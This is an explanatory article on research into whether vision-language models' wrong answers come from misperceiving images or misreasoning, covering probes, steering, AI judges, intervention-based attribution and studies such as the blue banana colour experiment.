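# Whether an AI model can tell a failure to see from a failure to reason

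## What it means to misperceive, to misreason, and to know which happened

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images or video as input. When a VLM answers a question about an image wrongly, it may have misread the image or reasoned badly from a correct reading, and the answer alone seldom shows which. Researchers, mostly in 2025 and 2026, have studied whether a model's internal state differs between these two kinds of error, whether the model acts on any such difference, and whether it can report it.

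### From image to answer

In the usual design, as Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, an image encoder extracts visual features, a projector maps them into the vector space that the language model uses for words, and the language model generates text from the combined input. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The language model then receives a row of *visual tokens*, vectors that represent pieces of the image much as other vectors represent words.

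*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, turns an image into tokens. The model divides an 896 × 896 pixel image into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, which leaves 256 visual tokens. Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide, so a road sign 20 pixels across shares its token with its surroundings. The number of tokens varies by model. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, always uses 576, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists caps from 70 to 1,120.

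Inside the language model every token, visual or textual, has a *hidden state*: the vector that the model holds for that token at a given layer. The layers form a stack (34 of them in the Gemma 3 model that Kitano and colleagues studied), and each layer adds a correction to what it receives. With $H^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden states of all tokens at layer $\ell$, the rule is

$$H^{(\ell+1)} = H^{(\ell)} + f^{(\ell+1)}(H^{(\ell)}).$$

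Part of the correction comes from attention, the operation through which one token's state takes in information from other tokens. Between text and image, a token can normally take in information only from tokens before it. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that visual tokens therefore cannot benefit from question text that comes after them. If the image comes first, its tokens have the same hidden states whether the question is about the speed limit or the weather, so the model has to select the relevant visual information at later tokens. After processing the whole input in one pass through the stack, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the question and everything the model has written so far (*LRCP*, 2026).

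### Why no clean border separates seeing from thinking

Not every VLM can be divided into an encoder that sees and a language model that thinks, because some have no encoder. For Gemma 4 12B, Google DeepMind replaced a 550-million-parameter encoder with a single matrix multiplication on patches of 48 × 48 pixels, which leaves the visual processing to the language model.

In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured which layers do this. They gave the model the same photographs with no caption, with the right caption and with captions from other photographs, and compared the hidden states at the image tokens. The states barely differed up to layer 12 of 48 and diverged after it. In another test, they processed image, sound and question separately up to a chosen layer, then joined them. Accuracy stayed near its normal 40.4% when the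 join came no later than about layer 12, and fell to the guessing level of 25% for later joins. The first quarter of the model works much like an encoder, although the model wasn't built with one. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched families of models with and without an encoder and found a similar shift of visual work into the early layers.

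A dedicated encoder does not settle the matter either. Kitano and colleagues followed the visual tokens through three models that have one, and found that the way the hidden states organised information about objects and positions kept changing from layer to layer. The route from image to answer also depends on the question. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, ran a model on one image but replaced the question tokens' hidden states with those from a run with a different image, so that the image and question tokens carried conflicting information. The answer followed the image tokens in 97% of cases when the task was to name an object in a natural photograph, but followed the question tokens in 91% when the task was to say how two objects lay relative to each other. In the second task, the relation, such as "left of", had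 already passed into the question tokens. It is debatable whether working out that relation counts as seeing or as reasoning.

Perception also doesn't always finish before reasoning begins. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, blocked a model's attention to the image while it was writing its answer. Short, direct answers did not lose accuracy if the question tokens had had access to the image earlier. Step-by-step answers did, but on artificial scenes the loss shrank once the model had written down the visual details it needed.

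So perception failure has to be defined by the function that failed, since it can't be defined by where the failure occurs. *Lost in Perception* (2026) defines perception as identifying what a diagram contains, how its parts are arranged and which concepts it depicts, and reasoning as deriving the answer from that information. This distinction works well for a number on a sign but less well for a spatial relation.

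### Four kinds of failure

In an invented example, a photograph shows a road sign that reads 50 km/h, and the question is how long it takes to drive 25 km at that limit. The right answer is 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5 hours, or 30 minutes.

In a *perception failure*, the model fails to extract the facts it needs from the input. For example, it misreads the sign as 60, then does the arithmetic correctly, dividing 25 by 60 to get an answer of 25 minutes.

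In a *reasoning failure*, the model extracts the needed facts correctly but draws a wrong conclusion from them. For example, it reads 50, divides it by 25 and answers 2 hours.

In a *use failure*, the model encodes the needed visual fact but does not use it in its answer. Here the hidden states encode the 50, but the model uses 60 because it learned in training to treat that as the limit on such roads. It again answers 25 minutes.

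In a *knowledge failure*, the model recognises what the image shows but lacks, or cannot recall, a fact needed to answer the question. This is unlikely with a sign that displays its speed limit, but a German town-entry sign sets a limit of 50 km/h without displaying the number. A model may identify that sign and still be unable to give the limit.

With the original sign, a model can answer "25 minutes" because it misread the sign or because it read the sign correctly but didn't use that reading, and nobody can tell which happened from the answer alone.

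The difference matters because a better input can fix a misreading but not bad reasoning. If the model misread the 50 as a 60, a sharper photograph or a closer crop may correct the error. If it read 50 correctly but divided the wrong way round, a user who takes a new photograph will get "2 hours" again. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* that a poor image should be repaired or retaken, an ambiguous question rewritten, and an object the model cannot identify passed to a more capable model.

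Published schemes divide the cases somewhat differently. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines $e(I)$ as the evidence that a model extracts from image $I$, and $\mathcal{P}$ as the process that leads properly from evidence to answer. A perceptual failure occurs when $e(I)$ lacks the decisive fact, and a "process failure" occurs when $e(I)$ contains it but the answer still differs from what $\mathcal{P}$ would give. In the paper's example, a model is shown a photograph of several cars in different colours and asked "What color is the car?" It lists every car with its colour and then commits to a single one. That is a use failure, but the definition also covers a model that reads 50 and divides the wrong way.

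Vo and colleagues divide knowledge failures by asking the question again with the name of the person or thing in it. A model shown a picture of Tom Cruise may fail on "What year was this actor born?" but succeed when the question includes his name. In that case, the model had the fact but could not reach it from the picture. If it fails again, they count the fact as unknown. They add that these labels record behaviour under a test and do not establish the true cause of an error, a caution that applies to every method of labelling errors.

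*MMErroR* (2026) has a separate category for misunderstanding the question. In the road sign example, a model that worked out the time for a return trip would fall into this category. One error can also lead to others. *Lost in Perception* traces cases in which a model misidentifies one element in a diagram, reasons from that false premise, and arrives at a wrong quantity. Anyone who counts the faulty steps in such an answer will find several, although only the first has an independent cause.

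### Three senses of "knowing"

Suppose the model misread the sign and answered 25 minutes. Saying that it "knows" it misread the sign could mean any of three things.

The information may be *decodable*, meaning that someone with access to the hidden states can recover it. The standard tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states or attention weights. Suppose half of 1,000 new answers are misreadings, so that guessing would classify about 500 correctly. If a probe trained on the hidden states classifies 850 correctly, the hidden states carry information about misreading. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it.

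The information may be *used*: it affects what the model does, such as whether it answers or declines. To show this, researchers have to intervene. One way is *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model generates its answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with a text-only task, multiple-choice questions with an extra option for declining. From questions that the model had answered correctly, they took 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, averaged the hidden states in each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a vector $v$. They added it at layer $\ell$ with a strength $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 2:

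$$\tilde{r}^{(\ell)} = r^{(\ell)} + \alpha v^{(\ell)},$$

where $r^{(\ell)}$ is the original hidden state and $v^{(\ell)}$ has 3% of its typical length. Steering towards high confidence made the model decline less often, and steering the other way made it decline more often. If a model declines 30 questions in 100 unaided, 15 with the vector added and 50 with it subtracted, the direction has a hand in the decision.

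Finally, the model may *report* the information in words, as in "I may have misread the sign". A common kind of report is *stated confidence*, which is how confident the model says it is, in words or as a number. This differs from *answer probability*, the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its own answer, which a researcher reads from the output distribution. A model that writes "I am 95% sure" has a stated confidence of 0.95, but it may have assigned a probability of only 0.55 to "25 minutes". Kumaran and colleagues collected both measures from four models. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than answer probability did, but it helped predict when the models would decline even after the researchers accounted for answer probability, so neither measure captures all the information available to the model.

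A probe can decode information that plays no part in a model's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count objects, fitted probes for the count at each layer, and copied hidden states from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the tokens on the objects with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying flipped the answer, so a weak probe result does not prove that a signal is absent or unused. The study tested probes for a count, but a probe for misreading could likewise find a signal the model doesn't use or miss one it does.

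A model can also use a signal without reporting it. In the steering experiment, the model acted on its confidence but output only the number of an option. Asking for a description may not help. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict what a request would require of a text-only model, such as looking something up or calculating. The probes got all the labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, depending on the model. The same models did substantially worse when they classified the same requests in words.

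A model's report about itself can even be correct when the model hasn't inspected its internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to. A model could likewise learn to write "I may have misread the sign" under every blurry photograph, and it would often be right. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore requires more than accuracy. The report must change when the internal state changes, the influence must not run through text the model has already written, and the report must arise from a representation of the state itself.

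### Reading the scores

Studies of these signals mostly score each answer, for example with a probe's estimate of how likely it is that the model misread the image, and then measure how well the scores separate the cases. *AUROC* is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With an AUROC of 0.80, a randomly chosen misreading scores higher than a randomly chosen correct reading 80% of the time.

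*PR-AUC* is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real positives, and recall is the share of real positives that the score flags. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of positive cases, so a PR-AUC can't be interpreted without knowing that share. A PR-AUC of 0.30 is three times the guessing level if 10% of the answers are misreadings, but no better than guessing if 30% are. Vo and colleagues report PR-AUC because some of their failure types are much rarer than others.

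*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the confidence a model gives and how often it is right at that confidence. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps across bins, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin. A model that gives 90% confidence on every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.20.

A model that gives 70% confidence on every answer and is right 70% of the time has a perfect ECE of 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC therefore matters more when a model has to choose which questions to decline.

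### Uncertain inputs and uncertain models

Research on uncertainty distinguishes *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the input, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the model. *FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) applies these terms to VLMs, using "aleatoric" for ambiguous image regions and underspecified questions, and "epistemic" for the model's own limits and gaps in its training data. The road sign example shows that either kind of uncertainty can affect either perception or reasoning, so these terms don't separate failures to see from failures to reason.

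| | Reading the sign | Working out the time |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty from the input | Mud covers part of the digit, which could be a 5 or a 6 | The question says "25" and omits the unit |
| Uncertainty from the model | The photograph is sharp, but the typeface was rare in training | The model is unsteady at division and gives different results on repeated tries |

A better photograph helps with the mud and perhaps with the typeface, but not with the missing unit, even though that uncertainty also comes from the input. Zhang and Carlone's measure of input uncertainty adds the spreads of the image and text representations, so a high value does not show whether the picture or the wording was the source. This does not matter for their purpose, which is to predict whether an answer is correct.

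Uncertainty also differs from failure. Zhang and Carlone point out that a model can assign high probability to an answer it has made up. A model with a firm habit of using 60 may answer "25 minutes" on every try, even when given a clear photograph.

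## How researchers decide which stage failed

A probe learns to detect misreadings from labeled examples, so researchers must first sort a model's errors into misreadings and other failures by some other method. They can have a judge classify each error, replace one stage of the model's work and check whether the answer improves, or ask the model extra questions about each stage.

### Judges that read the answer

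Researchers usually have another AI model judge which stage failed. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to classify 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. Their benchmark has 522 questions about photographs and videos that people find easy, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. For each error, the judge picked one primary cause from a list of eleven, grouped into three families.

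| Family | Definition | Share of errors | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The model misreads something the scene shows | 53% | Wrong object, person or role (20%); wrong size, distance or fit (12%); wrong orientation (12%) |
| Latent inference | The model misses or misreads something the scene only implies | 41% | Missed the decisive cue (21%); misread motion or sequence (8%) |
| Reasoning | The model has the facts right and draws the wrong conclusion | 5% | Misjudged a line of sight (3%) |

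Guo and colleagues rejected questions that need calculation or specialist knowledge, which left less room for faulty reasoning, so the 5% doesn't show that models rarely reason badly. The line between perception and latent inference is also debatable. They count a missed cue, the most common single cause of error, as a failure of latent inference, but overlooking a visible cue is a perception failure. If every missed cue were visible, perception would account for about 75% of the errors and latent inference for about 20%. When the researchers reran some of the models with tools for inspecting the images and videos more closely, errors from missed cues fell by 29% and errors from misidentified objects by 19%. Some of those runs also involved far more thinking, so this is only weak evidence that the missed cues were visible.

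The judge worked from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, which often isn't enough to tell which stage failed. One question asks where a child in a photograph would be facing, relative to a certain woman, after turning 90 degrees to the right. GPT-6 Astra answered that the child would face the woman's left side, but the child would not face her at all. The model may have misread which way the child was facing, or read it correctly and turned the child the wrong way. Its one-sentence answer fits both explanations, but the judge had to choose one. The choice is easier when an answer states the visual fact it rests on. For example, when asked whether a plough's chains were bearing its weight, the same model said no because the chains hung slack, when they were actually taut.

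Judges that read a model's step-by-step reasoning have more evidence, but the result still depends on what they look for. In *From Seeing to Thinking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to examine wrong answers that Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, gave on three sets of visual maths problems. They attributed 86.9% of the errors to perception. They prompted Haiku to check the model's output for five kinds of perception error: misidentified objects, wrong attributes, wrong spatial relations, wrong counts and misread text. The prompt has slots for the question, the output and the correct answer, but none for the image, and it includes no question about reasoning errors.

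Suppose a model reads a 50 km/h sign as 60 and then divides the wrong way round. The prompt would lead the judge to report a perception error, just as if the division had been correct. The 86.9% is therefore the share of wrong answers in which the judge found at least one perception error, and some of those answers may also contain a reasoning error that would have made them wrong anyway. *MMErroR* avoids this problem by using chains of reasoning that contain exactly one error, but a model's own wrong answers may contain more than one.

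Error shares from different studies are hard to compare because studies may classify the same error differently. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) attributes roughly 90% of errors to perception and reasoning together, and counts "hallucinated inferences" as reasoning errors. Guo and colleagues might have classified some of those as latent inference.

People don't settle the matter either, because they often disagree about causes. The usual measure of agreement between labellers is Cohen's kappa,

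$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of decisions on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people marked which of 17 kinds of error occurred in records of AI agents at work on reasoning tasks. They agreed on 86.8% of the yes-or-no decisions, but kappa was only 0.472. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 75% of decisions. An AI judge agreed with the two people slightly better than they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.538. A claim that a judge "matches human agreement" can therefore describe quite unreliable labels.

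### What the written reasoning leaves out

Even a perfectly reliable judge of the text can mislabel an error if the text doesn't reflect what produced the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) examined this in eight open models, using more than 5,000 pairs of images. In each pair, an image editor had removed one object from the second picture. The models answered the same question about both, and the study measured how far their answer probabilities moved:

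$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|,$$

where $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the probabilities of option $k$ with the original and the edited picture. If 30 percentage points move from one option to another, the shift is 0.3.

If written reasoning reflected the evidence behind an answer, models would mention the removed object more often when removing it caused a large shift. For reasoning written before the answer, the correlation between mentions and shifts averaged only 0.200 on one dataset and 0.129 on the other. The correlation was somewhat higher for explanations written after the answer, at 0.303 and 0.264.

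Noise probably lowers these figures. In a control with one model, passing pictures through the editor without removing anything still produced an average shift of 0.079 when the model reasoned first, compared with 0.138 for removing an object. Even so, if the reasoning doesn't mention an object, a judge can't assume that the object had no effect.

A judge can also mistake a use failure for a perception failure. If a model writes "the limit is 60" about a photograph of a 50 speed limit sign, a judge who compares the text with the photograph will call it a misreading, even if the model's hidden states encode the 50.

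A wrong statement about the image may have nothing to do with the final answer. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can reach the right answer through steps that misdescribe the image. The paper splits a model's reasoning into perception steps and reasoning steps, then uses vision-language models to check the perception steps against the image.

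Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, provide data on how often this happens. Five models each described 209 picture puzzles and then solved them in the same response. GPT-5.2 compared each description with a reference that people had verified. This is a narrower task than naming the cause of an error, and the judge did it well: it agreed with human labels on 92.8% of descriptions, with a kappa of 0.86. The published percentages imply these counts:

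| Model | Right answers after a correct description | Right answers after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 13 of 25 (52%) | 43 of 184 (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90 of 130 (69%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 of 193 (91%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 163 of 179 (91%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 156 of 177 (88%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |

For the three older models, a faulty description usually went with a wrong answer. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a faulty description made practically no difference to whether the answer was right. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that a model may use a detail it left out of its description, or may solve much of the problem before writing the description. They warn against reading their labels as a causal account. With the stronger models, a judge can correctly identify a faulty description and still learn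 almost nothing about why an answer is wrong.

### Replacing one stage at a time

A more direct test is to improve one stage and see whether the error goes away. *Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Perception and Reasoning Attribution (PARA). The method starts with the set $F$ of questions that a model got wrong on a benchmark.

1. **Better visual information.** A stronger reference model describes the image in exhaustive detail without seeing the question. The original model then answers twice, once from the description alone and once from the image and the description together. If either answer is right, the error joins the set $P$.
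2. **Better reasoning.** The original model describes the image, also without seeing the question. The reference model then answers the question from that description alone.
3. **The solvability check.** If the reference model answers correctly in step 2, the error joins the set $R$, but only if the reference model can also answer correctly from the original image. Otherwise a lucky guess on a problem that the reference model can't solve would count as evidence that the original model reasoned badly.

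Yang and colleagues run all this with two reference models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and count an error as recovered if either one recovers it. The results are two shares:

$$\text{perceptual headroom} = \frac{|P|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{reasoning headroom} = \frac{|R|}{|F|}.$$

Researchers measured perceptual and reasoning headroom for four models on 17 benchmarks, using 200 questions from each benchmark. The table lists perceptual headroom first and reasoning headroom second, as percentages of each model's errors.

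| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionBench (fine visual detail) | 43 / 20 | 42 / 13 | 38 / 19 | 35 / 16 |
| MMMU (university-level subjects) | 41 / 64 | 46 / 57 | 51 / 52 | 47 / 54 |
| MathVista (visual maths) | 24 / 9 | 15 / 6 | 22 / 8 | 18 / 9 |
| MME (broad mix of tasks) | 55 / 70 | 38 / 47 | 55 / 53 | 79 / 51 |
| Mean of all 17 | 46 / 43 | 43 / 36 | 45 / 33 | 48 / 36 |

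A benchmark's name doesn't reliably show why models fail on it. MathVista is meant to test mathematical reasoning, yet for all four models, better visual information fixed more errors there than better reasoning did. The cause can also differ between models. On MME, the two Qwen models have more room to improve in reasoning, while Gemma has more in perception, so a label for one model's error can't be applied to another model.

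The reasoning test depends on whether a model's description contains what the model saw. To check this, the researchers compared each model's accuracy from the image with its accuracy from its own description. The two were closely correlated across models and benchmarks ($R^2 = 0.97$), and the average loss in accuracy was between 0.1 and 3.4 points. This supports using the method on whole benchmarks, but it supports labelling single errors less strongly, because a model can have the same accuracy in both conditions and still get different questions wrong.

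PARA may also overstate the role of perception relative to reasoning. It has two reference models and two ways of using each description, so there are four chances to classify an error as perceptual. There are only two chances to classify it as a reasoning error, and those must also pass the solvability check. On multiple-choice questions, some of these tries will succeed by luck. If every try were an independent guess among four options, four tries would "recover" 68% of errors and two tries 44%. Real answers are not independent guesses, so the bias is smaller than that, but the headroom formulas don't correct for it.

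When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave models verified descriptions of the puzzles, accuracy rose in every category they tested. They caution that part of the gain may come from having the information as text, which may be easier for a model to use than an image, even one it saw correctly.

Some outside evidence supports the headroom figures. Yang and colleagues compared them with the gains from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding right answers. The gains were smaller where perceptual headroom was larger, and larger where better reasoning could fix more of the recoverable errors.

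### Errors without a single source

The two kinds of headroom overlap. Take an invented model that makes 100 errors. Only better visual information fixes 45 of them, only better reasoning fixes 20, either one fixes 15, and neither fixes the remaining 20. Then

$$\text{perceptual headroom} = \frac{45 + 15}{100} = 60\%, \qquad \text{reasoning headroom} = \frac{20 + 15}{100} = 35\%.$$

The two figures add up to 95%, but 20 errors remain unexplained rather than 5, because the sum counts 15 errors twice. Together, those 15 and 20 make 35 errors with no single source. The reasoning headroom is the same number only by coincidence.

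When a model gets only partial information from an image, either a better description or stronger reasoning may fix its error. Suppose it describes a speed limit sign as "a 5 and a second digit that is hard to read", then guesses 55. A stronger reasoner with the same description might work out that speed limits in that country are multiples of ten and answer 50. The original model would also have answered correctly if told that the sign reads 50. Whether researchers call this a perception failure or a reasoning failure depends on which fix they prefer.

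An error that neither intervention fixes may have two causes. Suppose the model misreads 50 as 60 and also divides the wrong way, so it computes 60 ÷ 25 and answers 2.4 hours. Correcting only the reading gives 50 ÷ 25, or 2 hours, and correcting only the method gives 25 ÷ 60 hours, or 25 minutes. Both answers are still wrong because both stages need repair. Other errors may remain because the question is too hard for the reference models or the answer key is wrong.

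Such cases are common in the PARA results. The published figures for Gemma 3 27B on MME imply that either intervention alone would fix about 49% of its errors. Only better visual information would fix about 30%, only better reasoning would fix about 2%, and neither would fix about 19%. On MathVista, neither intervention fixed 74% to 82% of the errors, depending on the model, so "mostly perceptual" could describe only the minority of MathVista errors that an intervention fixed.

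### Asking the model about each stage

In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) question the model about its stages while leaving those stages in place. They call their two extra questions "probes", but these are ordinary prompts that need no access to hidden states.

The localization question tests seeing by asking the model to draw a box around every instance of the object in the original question. In counting tasks, the boxes are right if their number equals the true count. In tasks about whether an object is present, they must also overlap the annotated object well enough. A model can recall that pigs have four legs, but to draw the boxes it has to locate each leg in the picture.

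The text-replacement question tests reasoning. Researchers replace the image with a correct, human-written text and ask the model the original question. If the model still fails, poor vision can't be the reason.

To test whether an answer uses what the model saw, Ding and colleagues compare two versions of an image, such as a photograph of a pig and a copy in which an editor has changed the number of legs. The question stays the same. With $A$ for the model's boxes, $C$ for its answer, and $v$ and $v'$ for the two images, they define

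$$\text{USE} = \Pr\left[\,C(v) \neq C(v') \mid A(v) \text{ differs from } A(v')\,\right].$$

This measure is the share of pairs in which the answer changes, among those in which the boxes change. If the boxes follow the edit but the model answers "four" both times, it has detected the change but not used it in its answer. Researchers can calculate the measure without knowing the right answer.

The tests sort every answer into one of five outcomes. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B on two of the six datasets, V\* and VLMs-are-Biased. V\* contains questions about small objects in large images, and VLMs-are-Biased contains counting questions about edited pictures of familiar things.

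| Outcome | Boxes | Answer from text | Final answer | V\*: Qwen / InternVL | VLMs-are-Biased: Qwen / InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Right | Any | Right | 22.5% / 0.5% | 2.1% / 0.9% |
| Right without seeing | Wrong | Any | Right | 36.6% / 52.4% | 2.1% / 6.9% |
| See error | Wrong | Any | Wrong | 38.2% / 47.1% | 69.3% / 88.6% |
| Think error | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Not tested | 0% / 0% |
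| Seen, not used | Right | Right | Wrong | 2.6% / 0% | 26.5% / 3.6% |

On most datasets, the models' answers followed what they had perceived. USE was 92% for Qwen and 78% for InternVL on BEAF, where an editor has removed an object from a photograph, and 85% and 68% on the natural photographs of NaturalBench. The two maths datasets, MathVerse and DynaMath, have no image pairs, so Ding and colleagues took the problems a model could solve from its own description and measured how many it also solved from the image, which gave 78% to 90%. On VLMs-are-Biased, USE fell to 11% for Qwen and 25% for InternVL.

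Researchers often replace the picture with a plain grey image and conclude that the model uses the picture if the answer changes. That test would have missed this failure, because the grey image changed 95% of Qwen's answers on VLMs-are-Biased. The picture does affect the answer, but mostly by triggering the familiar count. Qwen gave that count for 76% of the edited pictures and for only 17% of the same questions without an image.

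Ding and colleagues tested whether the labels point to the right remedy by giving the models more visual tokens or letting them reason step by step. On the V\* questions where Qwen's boxes were wrong, more visual tokens raised its accuracy from 49% to 78%, while it was 48% with step-by-step reasoning. On the MathVerse problems that Qwen failed even from text, step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy from 32% to 68%, while more visual tokens raised it only to 34%. The labels also helped within MathVerse, which suggests that the pattern isn't due only to the difference between the datasets (V\* is mostly about seeing and MathVerse mostly about geometry). Qwen's accuracy there was 72% when the labels determined which remedy each question got, and 64% when the researchers assigned the same mix of remedies at random.

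The localization question is a weak test of whether a model saw an object, because a model may see the object but be bad at drawing boxes. InternVL's boxes were right on only 0.5% of V\* questions, yet it answered 53% of them correctly, compared with 35% when it had no image. It must have seen something useful in many of the pictures, so some of the answers labelled "right without seeing" are mislabelled, and some of its "see errors" may be too.

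Boxes can also be less accurate than the answer. On BEAF, Qwen sometimes drew a box where the editor had removed the object. In 47% of those cases, when given more visual tokens, it still correctly answered that the object was absent. That figure fell to zero when the researchers put the boxes into the prompt before the question. The boxes are a separate output, and they don't always match the information the model uses to answer.

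The "think error" row also depends on the set-up. Where Ding and colleagues did not ask the text-replacement question, as on V\* and BEAF, they assumed the model would have passed it. Any reasoning failure on those datasets therefore appears as "seen, not used". Vo and colleagues' attribution tree for factual questions also relies on follow-up questions to the model.

### Which labels a probe can use

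To be useful, a label must contain information about the model's failure that can't be inferred from the question alone. Labels assigned by a judge may lack this information. Guo and colleagues found that when at least five models failed the same question, the judge typically assigned the same cause to 80% of them. The models may share weaknesses, or the judge may have inferred the cause from the question and the reference answer. In either case, a probe could reproduce most of the labels by recognising the type of question, without detecting anything about the failure.

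Even with better labels, a probe can score well without detecting the kind of error if the two kinds come from different sources. A probe trained on misreadings from V\* and reasoning failures from MathVerse could do this by distinguishing photographs from geometry diagrams. Both kinds of error should therefore come from one model and, as far as possible, from the same kind of question.

Wrong labels also limit what a test can show. If half the errors are misreadings and the judge mislabels a random 10% of each kind, a probe that perfectly separates misreadings from other errors will have an AUROC of only 0.90 against those labels. Systematic mistakes are worse, because a probe can learn them. If a judge calls every use failure a perception failure, a probe that agrees with the judge will look accurate while repeating the mistake.

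Intervention labels are better for telling perception failures from reasoning failures, provided that researchers train the probe only on errors that exactly one of the two interventions fixes. In the invented example, that leaves 45 perception failures and 20 reasoning failures. Always guessing "perception" would be right for 69% of these, so the probe has to beat that figure. Researchers should leave the 35 errors without a single source out of training but include them in the test, because such errors will also occur in real use, and a high score on the 65 clear cases does not show how the probe handles them.

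Pairs of edited images give the best labels for use failures, because the wording of the question can't give the answer away. These labels are reliable only for models that can draw accurate boxes. A probe trained on them also needs to be tested on unedited images, to show that it hasn't just learned to detect editing. Judge-based labels are good enough for a first survey of what goes wrong, or for finding candidate errors to test with an intervention.

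## Wrong answers given while the right visual evidence is inside the model

A model that answers "yellow" about a photograph of a blue banana may have failed to see the blue, or it may have encoded the blue and still given the colour that bananas usually have, which would be a use failure.

### The blue banana study

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten VLMs 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours and asked what colour each object was. They used a method called the *logit lens* to track the competition between the seen colour and the usual one.

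A model normally turns only its last layer's hidden state into words. It multiplies that state by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score called a *logit*. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. At layer $\ell$, the score for the seen colour is

$$s_{\text{seen}}^{(\ell)} = \max_{t \in T_{\text{seen}}} \left[\mathrm{LN}(h^{(\ell)}) \cdot W_t\right],$$

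where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at the last input token, LN is the model's final rescaling step, $W_t$ is the matrix row for token $t$, and $T_{\text{seen}}$ contains spellings such as "blue", "Blue" and "BLUE". The usual colour gets a score in the same way.

Suppose "yellow" scores 6 and "blue" scores 4 at layer 10, then "yellow" scores 9 and "blue" scores 12 at layer 20. The preliminary answer has changed from yellow to blue, and a lead of 3 makes "blue" about 20 times as probable as "yellow" ($e^3 \approx 20$). In the study, the seen colour typically took a stable lead between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. The researchers counted a success if the seen colour still led at the last layer and a failure if the usual colour did.

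They then checked whether the visual signal was weaker when the models failed. For each object, they measured the distance between the hidden states for the recoloured picture and for an ordinary one. Across the ten models, the average distance for successes was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average for failures. Six models showed no detectable difference, and in three the distance was larger for failures. Only LLaVA-v1.5-7B had a clearly weaker signal in its failures.

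They also trained linear probes on the seven smaller models. A tenth of the way through the layers, every probe had an AUROC above 0.86, and its average confidence was nearly the same for successes and failures. Five of the models show the range:

| Model | Seen colour leads at the last layer | Probe AUROC at 10% depth | Probe confidence: successes / failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 58% | 1.000 | 0.958 / 0.961 |
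| Qwen2-VL-7B | 75% | 0.995 | 0.905 / 0.909 |
| LLaVA-Next | 82% | 0.865 | 0.517 / 0.521 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 91% | 0.939 | 0.653 / 0.650 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 96% | 0.995 | 0.892 / 0.915 |

The probes may have detected something less specific than the colour. If they only separated recoloured pictures from ordinary ones, a probe that detected odd colouring would score as well as one that detected blue. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test.

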